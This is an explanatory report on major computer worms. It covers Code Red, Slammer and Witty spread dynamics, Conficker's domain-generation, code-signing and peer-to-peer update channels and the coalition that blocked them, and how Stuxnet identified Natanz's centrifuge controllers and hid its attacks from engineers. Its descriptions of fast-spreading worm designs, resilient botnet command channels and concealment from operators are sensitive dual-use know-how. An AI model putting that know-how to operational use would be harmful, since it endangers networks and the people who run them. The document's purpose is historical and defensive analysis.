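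On 19 July a second version of Code Red appeared, nearly identical to the first except that its random seed varied. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, at a peak of over 2,000 a minute. Staniford and colleagues estimated that each copy infected 1.8 machines an hour at first, while Moore, Shannon and Brown used 1.6. Those rates give a doubling time of 23 to 26 minutes. The first Slammer report gives 37 minutes, which is again the time one copy takes to infect one machine. Both worms' doubling times seem to contain the same error, so their ratio still holds, and Slammer spread more than 200 times as fast as Code Red.

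Code Red was slower because it had to open a connection to each address it tried. Most random addresses never answer, so its search routines spent most of their time waiting. The slides on Slammer give Code Red's rate as about 6 tries per second, which is what the model requires for 359,000 machines and 1.8 infections an hour per infected machine. Moore, Shannon and Brown observed about 11 tries per second, and the model does not explain the difference.

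Slammer's random number generator had a different flaw. Its author had copied a well-known formula but got one constant wrong and failed to clear a value left in memory. Two of the 32 binary digits in the addresses each copy generated therefore never changed, so no copy could reach more than a quarter of the internet, and many were confined to much shorter cycles of addresses. But each copy used as its seed the number of milliseconds since its machine had last started, which differed between machines. Different copies therefore followed different cycles, and together they covered every address.

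The author's mistakes hardly slowed Slammer, but they made it harder for defenders to identify the infected machines. With earlier worms, anyone monitoring a large network could eventually list every infected machine, because each would sooner or later try an address on that network. Many copies of Slammer would never do so, which is one reason the count of 75,000 is only a minimum.

### Witty

People once commonly assumed that a worm searching at random posed little threat to software that few people used. If 12,000 machines were vulnerable and each copy of the worm tried 10 addresses per second, roughly as Code Red did, the number of infected machines would take about seven hours to double and almost four days to grow from one to half of the total.

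The Witty worm, released on the evening of 19 March 2004, took about 45 minutes to infect a population of machines running firewall products from Internet Security Systems, a US company. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that it infected at most 12,000 machines. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, thought this too low, since some infected machines were damaged before anyone could observe them and others were behind firewalls that hid their traffic.

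Like Slammer, Witty sent single packets as fast as each connection allowed, averaging 970 per second at its peak. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first 10 seconds and 160 after 30. They calculated that the chance of one copy finding 110 victims that quickly by random search was below 1 in 10⁶⁰⁷, and inferred that the operator had prepared a list of targets or already controlled the machines. In the growth model, with 12,000 vulnerable machines and the peak sending rate throughout, a worm that starts from 160 machines reaches 90 per cent of them in about 40 minutes, compared with about 70 minutes from one machine. The head start saved perhaps half an hour, and most of Witty's advantage over Code Red came from its sending rate.

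Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes the claim that the Witty worm started from a prepared list of addresses. Witty's random-number generator could not produce about 10 per cent of internet addresses, yet some of the first infected machines had addresses in that 10 per cent, most of them in a range assigned to Fort Huachuca, a US Army base in Arizona. The worm cannot have reached those machines by picking their addresses at random. A prepared list would explain how they were infected, but so would any other way for a packet sent to one address to infect a machine at another.

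Witty carried a working payload that overwrote a randomly chosen part of the machine's hard disk after every 20,000 packets, until the machine crashed. Half of the infected machines had stopped sending packets within 12 hours, which Shannon and Moore attribute mainly to this damage. Destroying its hosts would normally limit a worm's spread, but Witty had infected most of its victims within the first hour.

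### Designs for faster worms

Six months before Slammer, Staniford and colleagues had studied how much faster than Code Red a worm could spread. A worm that searches at random takes a long time to find its first few thousand machines, and later its copies keep trying addresses that others have already tried. The researchers considered worms that start from a prepared list of likely targets and whose copies divide the search among themselves. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, raising the scanning rate from 10 to 100 addresses per second cut the outbreak to under an hour. Adding the target list and the divided search cut it to about 15 minutes. They also estimated that a worm carrying a nearly complete list of its targets could infect almost all of them in under 30 seconds.

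Two years later Staniford, Moore, Paxson and Weaver returned to this last design. In their abstract, which Granneman quotes in *The math behind Flash Worms*, they write that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time the worm would need to spread. In their new simulation, based on Slammer, it infected 95 per cent of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds.

Bradner (2003) wrote in a column that readers had been somewhat sceptical of the 2002 paper, and that Slammer then more than vindicated it. That is true of the speed, but the slides on Slammer report no sign of a prepared list or any other means of acceleration. Slammer therefore confirmed that a worm could outrun people, but it did not test the paper's designs. The half-second figure still comes from a simulation, which assumes that the operator has an accurate list of a million vulnerable machines.

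### How quickly defenders must react

*Internet Quarantine* examined how well a defence would have to perform to contain a worm, whatever technology it used. It simulated a worm with Code Red's properties (360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 tries per second) against two kinds of defence. One blocks all traffic from each machine known to have the worm. The other blocks any packet that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sent it. The initial simulations generously assumed that every machine on the internet took part and received each alert at the same moment. A defence counted as fully effective if no more than 1 per cent of vulnerable machines had the worm after 24 hours.

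Blocking individual machines worked only if defenders blocked each one within 20 minutes of its infection. This limit follows from the growth model, in which an infected machine takes 1/β, or about 20 minutes with these figures, to infect another. If defenders cut it off sooner, each copy infects fewer than one other machine on average and the outbreak dies out. For Slammer, the same reasoning gives a limit of roughly 10 seconds.

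Defenders who blocked the worm's code had two hours to respond, because a single alert protects everyone from every copy. That time shrinks quickly for faster worms. Defenders had 18 minutes to keep the infection to 10 per cent when the worm made 100 tries per second, and two minutes when it made 1,000. The β in that last case is almost the same as in the worked example for Slammer, which scanned faster but had fewer vulnerable machines to infect.

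The results were worse when only part of the internet took part. In one simulation, the 100 best-connected networks, mostly large internet providers, filtered out the worm's code on 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks. A worm trying 100 addresses per second still infected at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines within a day, however quickly the providers reacted, because it spread over the remaining paths. Against a worm at Code Red's speed, the 40 largest providers kept the infection below 5 per cent when they took two hours to react. Filters at the edge of three-quarters of customer networks were much less effective, and the worm still reached more than a quarter of its targets. Moore, Shannon and colleagues concluded that a defence would have to be automatic, start within minutes and cover nearly every path, which they called a daunting task.

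### Where people still have time

In an outbreak as fast as Slammer's, both the operator and the defenders can only make decisions in advance. In the growth model, if someone released Slammer on one machine and noticed a mistake two and a half minutes later, the worm would already be on more than half of the vulnerable machines. Any rule about where the worm should go or when it should stop had to be in its 376 bytes from the start.

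Defenders can also write rules for an automatic filter in advance, but then nobody checks each case before the filter acts. A filter that wrongly identifies a machine as infected cuts off an innocent user. Slammer was easy to filter because its port had few other uses. If it had attacked web servers or the system that looks up internet names, blocking its port could have done more harm than the worm, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues.

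Slower worms give people more time to decide how to respond. Code Red grew exponentially from about 11:00 to 16:30 UTC on 19 July, which was long enough for staff at one university to notice the congestion and put a filter on a router. The filter could protect their own network, but the wider outbreak continued until midnight, when the worm was programmed to stop spreading.

Extra time helps defenders only if they notice the worm. Staniford and colleagues described a hypothetical worm that would spread only through connections users were already making, for instance in file-sharing networks, instead of scanning for targets. It would spread more slowly than Code Red and produce almost no unusual traffic, and they argued that it could infect 10 million machines. Even a fast worm could be hard to detect afterwards. Moore, Paxson and colleagues thought that if Slammer had stopped scanning after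 10 minutes, defenders would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

Patching in advance protects the patched machines and slows the worm's spread among the rest. If nine in ten of Slammer's victims had installed the patch, the worm would have doubled about every 85 seconds and taken about 18 minutes to reach half of the remaining 7,500. Most administrators still couldn't have responded in time, but there would have been less congestion and far fewer machines to clean up.

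Machines with wrong clocks kept the Code Red worm alive after its stop date, and it spread again on 1 August. Each copy at first infected 0.7 machines an hour, fewer than in July, from which Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines. Moore, Shannon and Brown nevertheless counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, more than three-quarters of the July figure. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but on either estimate, doubling about every hour was fast enough for the worm to reach most of the remaining vulnerable machines within a day.

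Patches also have to exist, and people need time to install them. Slammer's victims had had six months to install the patch, while Witty's had about a day, because the worm appeared the evening after the vulnerability and its fix became public. Shannon and Moore took this as proof that security could not depend on users installing patches, and pointed out that everyone Witty infected had been running a firewall. They were right about Witty, since few people install an update within a day of its release, but Slammer could not have infected any machine whose owner had installed the patch.

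## How did Conficker's operators keep in touch with it, and what happened when they were cut off?

Unlike Slammer's author, Conficker's operators left most decisions for later. Their worm appeared in November 2008, installed itself on millions of Windows machines and regularly checked for new programs to run. In February 2009 a coalition of companies and researchers began blocking the addresses it checked. Over the next two months the operators released new versions that could receive programs in other ways.

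### How Conficker spread

On 23 October 2008, about four weeks before Conficker appeared, Microsoft patched the flaw that the worm exploited. An attacker could use the flaw without a password or any action by the user. Chinese hackers had reportedly put an exploit on sale for $37.80, according to *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009), an SRI International study of the code.

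The first version, variant A, could spread only through this flaw. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to enter a network that SRI was monitoring, which was little more than usual. The number began to rise at 6 pm and reached 115,000 an hour by 9 the next morning. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review of the defence against the worm for the US Department of Homeland Security, takes these figures from a magazine article. On these figures, the number doubled at least once every three hours on average, which is much slower than Code Red. But one security firm estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January, so Conficker had plenty of machines to infect.

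Variant B followed on 29 December with two more ways to spread. It tried more than 240 common passwords on shared network folders, and it copied itself to USB drives, where it posed as the Windows option to open the folder and view its files. USB drives carried it onto computers it could not otherwise have reached, including some inside the US government. Anyone who saved files to a USB drive before cleaning a computer would also reinstall the worm when they plugged the drive back in.

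Once on a machine, Conficker closed the Windows flaw to other malware but left a way in for further copies of itself. It also turned off Windows' automatic updates, and later variants blocked security programs from updating (Piscitello, *Conficker Summary and Review*, 2010). As a result, an infected machine often could not download the tools to remove the worm.

Variant A also quit if it found a Ukrainian keyboard layout, and it did not attack addresses that a location database placed in Ukraine. Some analysts suspected that the operators lived there and wanted to avoid breaking local law. The checks are weak evidence of that, since anyone could have added them to mislead investigators. They do seem to have worked, because Porras and colleagues found that Ukraine and Russia suffered more from variant B, which dropped the keyboard check, than from variant A.

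The operators had written this rule in advance, but part of it depended on a database that each copy downloaded from a company's website. The database later moved, which may have slowed variant A, and the operators built it into variant B.

Researchers labelled the variants differently. The labels below are SRI's; Microsoft used C for SRI's B++ and D for SRI's C.

| Variant | Appeared | How it spread | Where it got new programs |
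|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | Windows flaw | 250 domain names a day |
| B | 29 December 2008 | Windows flaw, shared folders, USB drives | 250 different names a day |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | As B | As B, or sent directly by another machine |
| C | 5 March 2009 | No spreading code | Other infected machines, or 500 names a day out of 50,000 |
| E | 7 April 2009 | Windows flaw | Other infected machines |

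### A new list of names every day

Botnet operators had usually built into their programs a few dozen fixed addresses, which defenders had become good at blocking. Conficker's operators made each copy compute new addresses every day. These are called rendezvous points, because the operators and the infected machines could make contact there without first sending each other the address.

Each copy of variant A got the date from a popular website, such as Google or Yahoo. It used the date as the seed for a random number generator, which produced 250 meaningless domain names ending in .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz. All copies used the same generator and date, so they all produced the same list. A shared seed had been a mistake in the first version of Code Red, but Conficker's operators used one deliberately.

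The operators could also compute the list for any future date. To send out a program, they needed to register only one of that day's names and set up a server there. Copies of variant A went through the list every three hours and copies of B every two, so the program would reach nearly every infected machine that was online that day. To keep the operators out, defenders had to stop them from using any of the 250 names.

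Other people could work out the list too, and several researchers soon did. To prevent them from taking over the botnet, the operators signed each program with a private key that only they had. Every copy of Conficker carried the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one, and threw away any program that failed the check. A rival or researcher who registered one of the domain names could count the machines that made contact but could not make them run a program. This also meant that defenders could not send Conficker a program to remove it.

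The operators kept this protection up to date. Variant B used MD6, a method for computing a program's digital fingerprint that Ron Rivest's group at MIT had published only weeks earlier. The group's code turned out to contain a bug. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) reports that variant B had the same bug, though nobody could have used it to take control of infected machines. Variant C contained Rivest's fix.

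The SRI team registered some of the names, which let it estimate how many machines had the worm. Over several weeks, variant A made contact from 4.7 million internet addresses and B from 6.7 million. Many machines change address often, so Porras and colleagues put active infections at under one million for A and under three million for B. An employee of F-Secure put the peak at 15 million. F-Secure had based an earlier estimate on a counter that each copy kept of the machines it had infected, but the counter also went up when a copy reinfected a machine. Adding up the counters for just seven countries gave more than 27 million. SRI's estimates are more reliable for early 2009, although the number of infections kept growing after that.

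### Blocking the names

A few months earlier, defenders had tried registering domain names in advance against a botnet called Srizbi. The security firm FireEye kept Srizbi's operators out for about two weeks but could not afford to continue, and the operators regained control. By January 2009 another firm, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 Conficker names a day, as many as variants A and B produced together. It was paying for this itself, and on 28 January it asked ICANN for help with the cost.

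On 3 February, people from ICANN, the FBI, Microsoft and several security organisations met in Atlanta with the companies that ran the five suffixes variant A used. Those companies agreed to block the names, and ICANN waived its fees. The Chinese authorities soon agreed to block names ending in .cn, one of three suffixes that variant B had added. From then on, researchers computed the lists of names ahead of time and sent them to the organisations that ran each suffix. The defenders pointed many of the names at sinkholes, servers that record every infected machine that contacts them.

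Some of the names already had owners. One name on the list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and traffic from the many infected machines trying it could have slowed or crashed the airline's website. The airline redirected the name to a sinkhole.

The coalition, later known as the Conficker Working Group, announced itself on 12 February. By then it had registered every name for the next ten days. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of the worm's authors.

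Four days later variant B++ appeared, which could receive a signed program directly from another machine, so the operators no longer depended entirely on domain names. Porras and colleagues thought the operators might have added this in response to the blocking, or might only have wanted a more efficient way to send updates.

The operators then got a much larger change past the block. On 5 March some machines with variant B began to upgrade to variant C, apparently through domain names that the defenders believed they had blocked. The Working Group failed to register one name on 10 March and another on 17 March, and more machines upgraded. The Rendon Group mentions two missed names in its chronology but three in its analysis. The third may have been the name used for the first upgrades.

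The Working Group had to cover 500 domain names a day for the 34 days between its announcement and 17 March, about 17,000 in all. It made three mistakes and got more than 99.9 per cent of the names right, but nearly a million machines still upgraded. As far as the SRI team knew, all of these machines had been running variant B, and no machine with variant A ever received the upgrade.

### Fifty thousand names

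Variant C generated 50,000 domain names a day instead of 250 and spread them over 110 top-level domains (the last part of a name, such as .com or .uk), most of which belong to countries. Each infected machine picked 500 of these names at random and tried each one once.

This made the defenders' work much harder, but it also made each name the operators registered less useful to them. If they registered one name from a day's list, each infected machine would have a 500/50,000, or 1 per cent, chance of trying it that day. Out of a million infected machines, about 10,000 would contact it. If the operators registered one name from each new list for 30 days, a given machine would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent, chance of trying at least one of them. To reach half of the machines in a single day, the operators would need about 70 names.

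Blocking most of the names was not enough. If defenders blocked 99 per cent, 500 names would remain open. An operator who registered all 500 would reach more than 99 per cent of the machines that day, because each machine would try about five of them on average. Piscitello concluded that blocking names "does not scale", because a longer list spread over more countries involves more organisations and makes mistakes more likely.

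The operators also made variant C harder to monitor. It ignored a list of addresses that included those of security companies, and it contacted any other address at most once per round, even if defenders had pointed many domain names at the same sinkhole.

The new search was due to begin on 1 April, which left the Working Group less than four weeks. ICANN contacted the operators of more than 100 country domains, which it had never tried to do in an emergency. Most cooperated, but some said they needed a court order or that their national rules did not allow them to cooperate, and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

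### Updates passed from machine to machine

Some members of the Working Group suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to use up their time. Variant C could also get programs from other infected machines through a peer-to-peer network, and the operators had disguised this part of the code more carefully than any other. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) reconstructed that code in *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation*.

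A copy of variant C found others by scanning the internet. It could work out from any address which ports a copy there would be listening on, so it did not need a list of other copies. When two copies connected, they compared the version numbers of their latest programs. The copy with the newer program sent it to the other, which checked the signature, ran the program and offered it to every copy it connected to afterwards.

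The operators therefore needed to place a new program on only one infected machine, and it would spread to the others much as a worm does. They did not have to register a domain name or run a server that defenders could block. When the SRI team published its analysis in September 2009, defenders still had no method comparable to blocking domain names for disrupting these exchanges between machines.

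A copy of variant C searched for domain names only when it had no program to share or when its peer-to-peer code failed to start. This fits the suspicion that the names had become a backup, although 50,000 of them a day would still have been useful to the operators if the peer-to-peer code had not worked.

A flaw in variants A and B limited their scanning to a quarter of the internet's addresses, so most machines with variant C should have been in that quarter. Variant C nevertheless searched the whole internet for other infected machines. The SRI team suggested that the operators either did not know about the flaw or wanted to find machines that had been infected through a USB drive or by another machine on the same network. The peer-to-peer code was also simpler in style than the rest of variant C and in a different programming language, so the team guessed that somebody else had written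 it.

### 1 April and variant E

The starting date was in variant C's code, so journalists learned of it, and many expected an attack on 1 April. The Working Group did not expect one, and its press material described the date as the start of a new stage, with no major event planned.

Nothing happened on the day. The Rendon Group writes that the defenders blocked all of the names, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that a few countries said their rules forbade it. The quiet day doesn't prove that the block was complete, because the operators may not have tried to use any of the names while so many people were watching, and they had another way to reach the worm.

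They used it about a week later to send variant E to machines that had variant C. Variant E installed Waledac, a program for sending spam, and a fake antivirus program meant to frighten people into paying for it. Both appear to have been other criminals' products, so the operators had probably rented out the botnet. They may have planned to install fake antivirus software from the beginning, since variant A had tried every five minutes to download such a program from a fixed address.

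*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the fake program cost between $50 and $100 and that close to a million people bought it. Variant E could reach only about a million machines, so the sellers must have found some of these buyers in other ways. In 2011 police in several countries arrested several people associated with the $72 million scheme, but the arrests did not establish who had written Conficker.

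The operators set variant E to delete itself on 3 May but left variant C in place so that they could use the machines again. By mid-2010 they had released no further variant and, as far as the defenders could tell, had not tried to send the machines anything else.

### Success at blocking and failure at cleaning up

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group, and nearly all counted keeping the operators from controlling the botnet as a success. But they were judging their own work, and variant E had shown that the operators could still reach machines infected with variant C. The claim is stronger for variants A and B, which were on several million machines and received no known update after March 2009.

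Nobody knows what the operators would have done without the block. One member claimed only that the defenders had made "one guy's life really hard for a while". The members conceded that a determined author would have found a mistake in their lists and used it, and the Rendon Group thought that Conficker's author had not tried very hard. The publicity may have put the operators off, or they may have already earned what they wanted.

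The members judged the cleanup of infected machines much more harshly, and some called it an "absolute failure". They had spent February and March on domain names, and several had assumed they only needed to hold the operators off until people installed the patch. But the people who still had Conficker were mostly those who did not install patches, and the worm had switched off their automatic updates. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, heard from organisations whose cleaned machines caught the worm again after a restart, and wrote a program to protect those machines.

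The Working Group also had no plan for how its work would end. Its members were volunteers, many with other full-time jobs, and they had to block new names every day for as long as infected machines remained. Some country-domain registries later stopped blocking variant C's names because of the cost or doubts about their legal position.

Conficker kept spreading after its operators lost command of variants A and B. Those variants no longer received orders, but they didn't need any to find and infect new machines. A year after the worm's release they were on between five and thirteen million computers, and cleaning had made no visible difference. Variant C could still receive orders but had no code for spreading, which returned only briefly, in variant E. The number of addresses with variant C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December.

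### Six years of infections

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, of Delft University of Technology, used the Working Group's sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to study how long the infections lasted in 62 countries.

The researchers measured the infection by counting the addresses seen in each hour and taking the average. The sinkholes recorded 223 million different addresses in 2009 alone, because many internet providers keep giving their customers new ones. A German customer typically got a new address every day, whereas a Dutch customer might keep the same one for months, so a count over a week would make Germany look far worse. The hourly average misses machines that are switched off at the time, but it allows a fairer comparison between countries and over time.

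In the typical country, infections began to decline steadily only around the end of 2010, almost two years after the Working Group began blocking domain names. By then the worm had probably infected most of the machines it could reach. The number of infections then fell by a nearly constant percentage each week. The median country lost 37 per cent of its infections a year, so the number halved about every 18 months. The slowest countries lost about 23 per cent a year and the fastest more than 50 per cent. Nearly a million machines still had Conficker after six years.

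Several governments and industry bodies had started national campaigns to speed up this kind of cleaning. In Germany, a centre identified infected computers, notified their owners through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a helpline. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had similar schemes by late 2011, and Finland had run one since 2005.

Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with campaigns cleaned up faster. If the campaigns had made no difference, a gap between the two groups as large as the one they measured would still arise by chance 54 per cent of the time. The test should have revealed a large effect, but it could easily have missed a small benefit because one of the groups had so few countries. Staff at the German centre also said that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the centre opened.

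One possible reason is that the Working Group had cut off the operators. Participants in the German and Dutch campaigns said they had passed the Conficker data to internet providers, which may have decided that a botnet without an operator was not worth the expense of contacting customers. Two North American providers that did contact their customers reported that some ignored repeated notices, while others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

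Differences in wealth and software explained more of the variation between countries than the campaigns did. Countries with high rates of unlicensed software had infection peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates, after the researchers allowed for general technical development and for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their software. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the use of those versions of Windows, so the owners of infected machines replaced or upgraded them later than other people did.

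The machines still infected with Conficker remained a risk after its operators abandoned them. In late 2014 the researchers compared the Conficker records with those of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, and found that 15 per cent of GameoverZeus's addresses also appeared in the Conficker data. Changing and shared addresses may have inflated this overlap, but it was still 6 per cent when they compared the records one day at a time.

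Nearly seven years after the outbreak, DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reported that more than 700,000 infected addresses were still routinely contacting Conficker's rendezvous points. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the coalition's papers, warns network managers who find the worm that they are still running very old machines and should expect to find other intruders on the same network.

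## How did Stuxnet find and attack its target behind an air gap?

Stuxnet was meant to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The computers that controlled those centrifuges had no internet connection, so Stuxnet's operators could not count on sending it new programs over the internet, as Conficker's had done. The worm therefore had to carry a description of its target and a complete plan of attack.

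VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, found Stuxnet in June 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, wrote in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that senior officials later seemed eager to take credit for it when they spoke to a New York Times reporter. He compared the two different attacks that researchers have found in the code. Version 0.5, submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, closed valves. Three later versions, which analysts call 1.x, date from June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010 and changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors.

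### The centrifuges and their controllers

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride so fast that the slightly heavier molecules gather near the wall. One machine separates very little, so an enrichment plant connects many in a cascade, where each stage passes its gas to the next. A cascade at Natanz had 164 IR-1 centrifuges in 15 stages. The IR-1 was an obsolete model that Iran never managed to run reliably. Langner writes that Iran put up with constant breakages because it could build the machines faster than they broke.

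Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs), in this case made by the German company Siemens, ran the machinery. In Langner's reconstruction, each cascade had one S7-315 controller, which set the motor speeds. A larger model, the S7-417, handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades as part of a protection system that kept the plant running when centrifuges failed.

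A PLC has no screen or keyboard, so engineers write its program on a Windows computer, often a laptop, using Siemens software called Step 7. They connect the laptop to the PLC, load the program and disconnect, and the PLC then runs by itself. The laptop was the weak point of the air gap because engineers had to copy files to it and plug it into the PLC, even if it never went online.

### From a USB stick to an engineer's laptop

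The fullest account of the 1.x versions is the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, which Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien wrote for Symantec in 2011. They learned from the code how the worm could spread, but they describe its actual route into the plant as speculation. They suggest that a contractor or insider first carried it in, knowingly or not, perhaps on a USB stick.

The 1.x versions could start from a USB stick without anyone deliberately opening a program. The two versions from 2010 used a then-unpatched flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts. Once the worm was running, it hid its files on the stick so the next user would not see them.

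On a local network, Stuxnet spread through a flaw in Windows' printing service and the flaw that Conficker had used. It also copied itself to shared folders and to computers running WinCC, the Siemens software that displays a plant's readings to its staff. It reached the WinCC computers using a database password that Siemens had built into the product.

Engineers also carried the worm in their Step 7 projects, which are folders that hold a PLC's program and settings. Stuxnet added itself to these folders and ran when somebody opened the project on another computer. It skipped the sample projects that came with Step 7 and any project unused for three and a half years, so it mostly infected projects that engineers were likely to open again.

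Symantec thought the worm probably spread through the plant's local network first and then travelled by USB stick to a laptop that was never connected to any network.

On a computer with Step 7, Stuxnet replaced the file that the software uses to communicate with a PLC. The original file offered 109 functions. The replacement passed requests for 93 of them to the original and intercepted the other 16, which included reading, writing and listing the PLC's code. An engineer could keep working normally while the worm inspected any PLC that the computer connected to.

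### The target description

The worm checked every 15 minutes whether it had found a suitable PLC. Most of the checks were about frequency converters, also called drives, which set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of the current they supply. The PLC had to be connected to enough drives of the right makes, through a particular Siemens communications module.

| What the worm checked | What it required | What happened otherwise |
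|---|---|---|
| Type of PLC | Siemens S7-315-2 | It did not install the speed attack |
| Communications module | Siemens CP 342-5 | It did not install the speed attack |
| Motor drives | At least 33, made by Vacon of Finland or Fararo Paya of Iran | It did not install the speed attack |
| Speed, checked after installation | 807 to 1,210 Hz | The countdown to the attack did not advance |

The worm installed one version of the attack if most of the drives came from Vacon and another, which did much the same thing, if most came from Fararo Paya. The program also allowed for drives that reported their speed in tenths of a hertz.

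A threshold of 33 drives is low for a cascade with 164 motors, so other factories could also have met it. The speed range was more selective. Mains electricity alternates at 50 or 60 Hz, so a plant that used the right drives to run pumps or fans at ordinary speeds would never have started the countdown.

Other details in the code fit Natanz more closely. The program could handle up to six groups of 31 drives. Five groups would have covered only 155 motors, so a cascade of 164 needed all six. One of the attacks returned the motors to 1,064 Hz at the end. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that an official from a government that tracked Iran's programme had given exactly this figure for the IR-1 two years earlier. Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington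 could not confirm that Natanz used either make of drive. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected the plant, did not know which drives it had.

The 1.x versions of the worm still carried the older valve attack, and according to Symantec they copied parts of it to the larger S7-417 whenever an engineer updated that PLC's program. Symantec found no check of the attached equipment comparable to the one for the speed attack. A necessary function was missing, so the copied code did not run. But if an unrelated program used the same block number, the worm could accidentally change three bytes of it, so the target description did not guarantee that other PLCs were left untouched.

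### Changing the motors' speed

After installing itself on a matching S7-315, the program did nothing to the motors for about two weeks. It read the drives' reported speeds and, once a minute, added the number of suitable reports, up to 60, to a counter. The counter started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104. At 60 a minute, this took just under 13 days. The program then waited another two hours.

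It then set the maximum frequency to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes and ordered the motors to run at that maximum. Afterwards it let the PLC's normal program resume and restarted the counter, this time from zero, so the next wait lasted about 27 days. The second attack took 50 minutes. It set the frequency to 2 Hz, almost a standstill, and then to 1,064 Hz. After another 27 days, Stuxnet repeated the first attack, and it continued to alternate between the two.

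A full cycle took about 53 days, and the program interfered with the motors for only 65 minutes of that time. When one PLC finished its wait, the worm on the Windows computer triggered the others under that computer's control, so several could attack almost simultaneously.

The stress on a spinning rotor's wall grows with the square of the rotor's speed, so raising the speed from 1,064 to 1,410 Hz would increase the stress by about 76 per cent. Albright and colleagues calculated that the wall would move at 443 metres per second at 1,410 Hz, and the IR-1's aluminium rotor could withstand only about 440 to 450 metres per second.

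But the motors may never have reached 1,410 Hz. For most of the attack, the worm set the Vacon drives to accelerate by 0.3525 Hz per second, which would have added about 317 Hz in 15 minutes. Albright and colleagues had heard that Iran often ran its centrifuges at 1,007 Hz to reduce breakages. From there, the motors would have reached 1,324 Hz and needed another four minutes to reach 1,410. Even so, the rotors might have broken, because they vibrate violently at certain speeds and may have passed through one of them.

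The effect of the slowdown is just as uncertain. Langner writes that it brought the centrifuges almost to a stop and back up again, and that they could have broken each time they passed through a dangerous speed. Albright and colleagues thought the centrifuges might have slowed so gradually that they lost less than 200 Hz before the attack ended. If so, they would have passed through fewer of these speeds, or none.

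Langner infers that the operators wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives and leave Iran's engineers unable to explain the failures, and he doubts that they wanted to destroy all of the machines at once. The speed attack did not disable the protection system, which could still shut off a broken centrifuge and release gas from its cascade. The operators could have disabled it with a small piece of code they had already written for the valve attack. The program also came back a month later with a different attack, which suggests they expected many centrifuges to survive the first one.

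### What the plant's staff saw

The attack would work only if the staff at Natanz saw normal speeds on their screens. According to Symantec, the worm recorded the drives' earlier frequencies and played them back to WinCC during the attack, through the file it had replaced on the Windows computer.

Langner disputes this. He writes that only the valve attack replayed recordings, and that the speed attack suspended the PLC's normal program. WinCC reads the motor speeds from the PLC's memory, not from the drives. With the normal program suspended, nothing updated that memory, so it kept the last values from before the attack. A rotor's speed hardly varies in normal operation, so an unchanging number would not have looked suspicious.

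Langner adds that the valve attack's method of replaying readings would not have worked on the smaller S7-315. That does not fully answer Symantec, which says the playback happened on the Windows computer, not in the PLC. But both agree that the worm suspended the PLC's normal program, and in Langner's explanation that alone was enough to produce normal readings. Either way, staff looking at the screen would have seen a normal speed. Nobody has established, however, that Natanz used WinCC to monitor these motors, and Langner could not find it in any photographs or videos of the control rooms.

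Checking the PLC's code from an infected laptop would not have revealed Stuxnet either. If an engineer asked for a block of code that the worm had altered, the laptop showed a clean copy, and the worm's own blocks did not appear in the list of blocks. If the engineer loaded a new version of the main program, the worm infected it on the way to the PLC.

Stuxnet could not hide every sign of the attack. Langner points out that the slowdown should have been audible to anyone in the centrifuge hall who took off their ear protection. An infected WinCC computer also contacted the PLCs every five seconds, which was easy to see in a laboratory recording of the traffic. To notice this traffic at Natanz, someone would first have had to suspect the controls rather than the centrifuges, which already had a long history of breaking.

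### The earlier attack on the valves

Version 0.5 attacked the protection system, which version 1.x did not target. In *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013), a report for Symantec, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues reconstructed how the attack worked.

This version identified its target from the labels engineers had given valves and sensors in the Step 7 project. A label such as PV-A21-8-160 denotes a valve on centrifuge 160 of cascade 8 in module A21. The worm looked for modules numbered A21 to A28, up to 18 cascades in a module, and 163 or 164 centrifuge valves in a cascade. It also checked that each stage had no more centrifuges than the corresponding stage at Natanz. It then scored the cascades by how their equipment was arranged and chose the six with the highest scores.

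After infecting an S7-417, the program waited for about a month until the plant was running steadily. It started the attack only if at least one cascade had operated for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297 days. Most pressures also had to be in the expected range, and between three and seven of a certain group of valves had to have opened in the previous two days.

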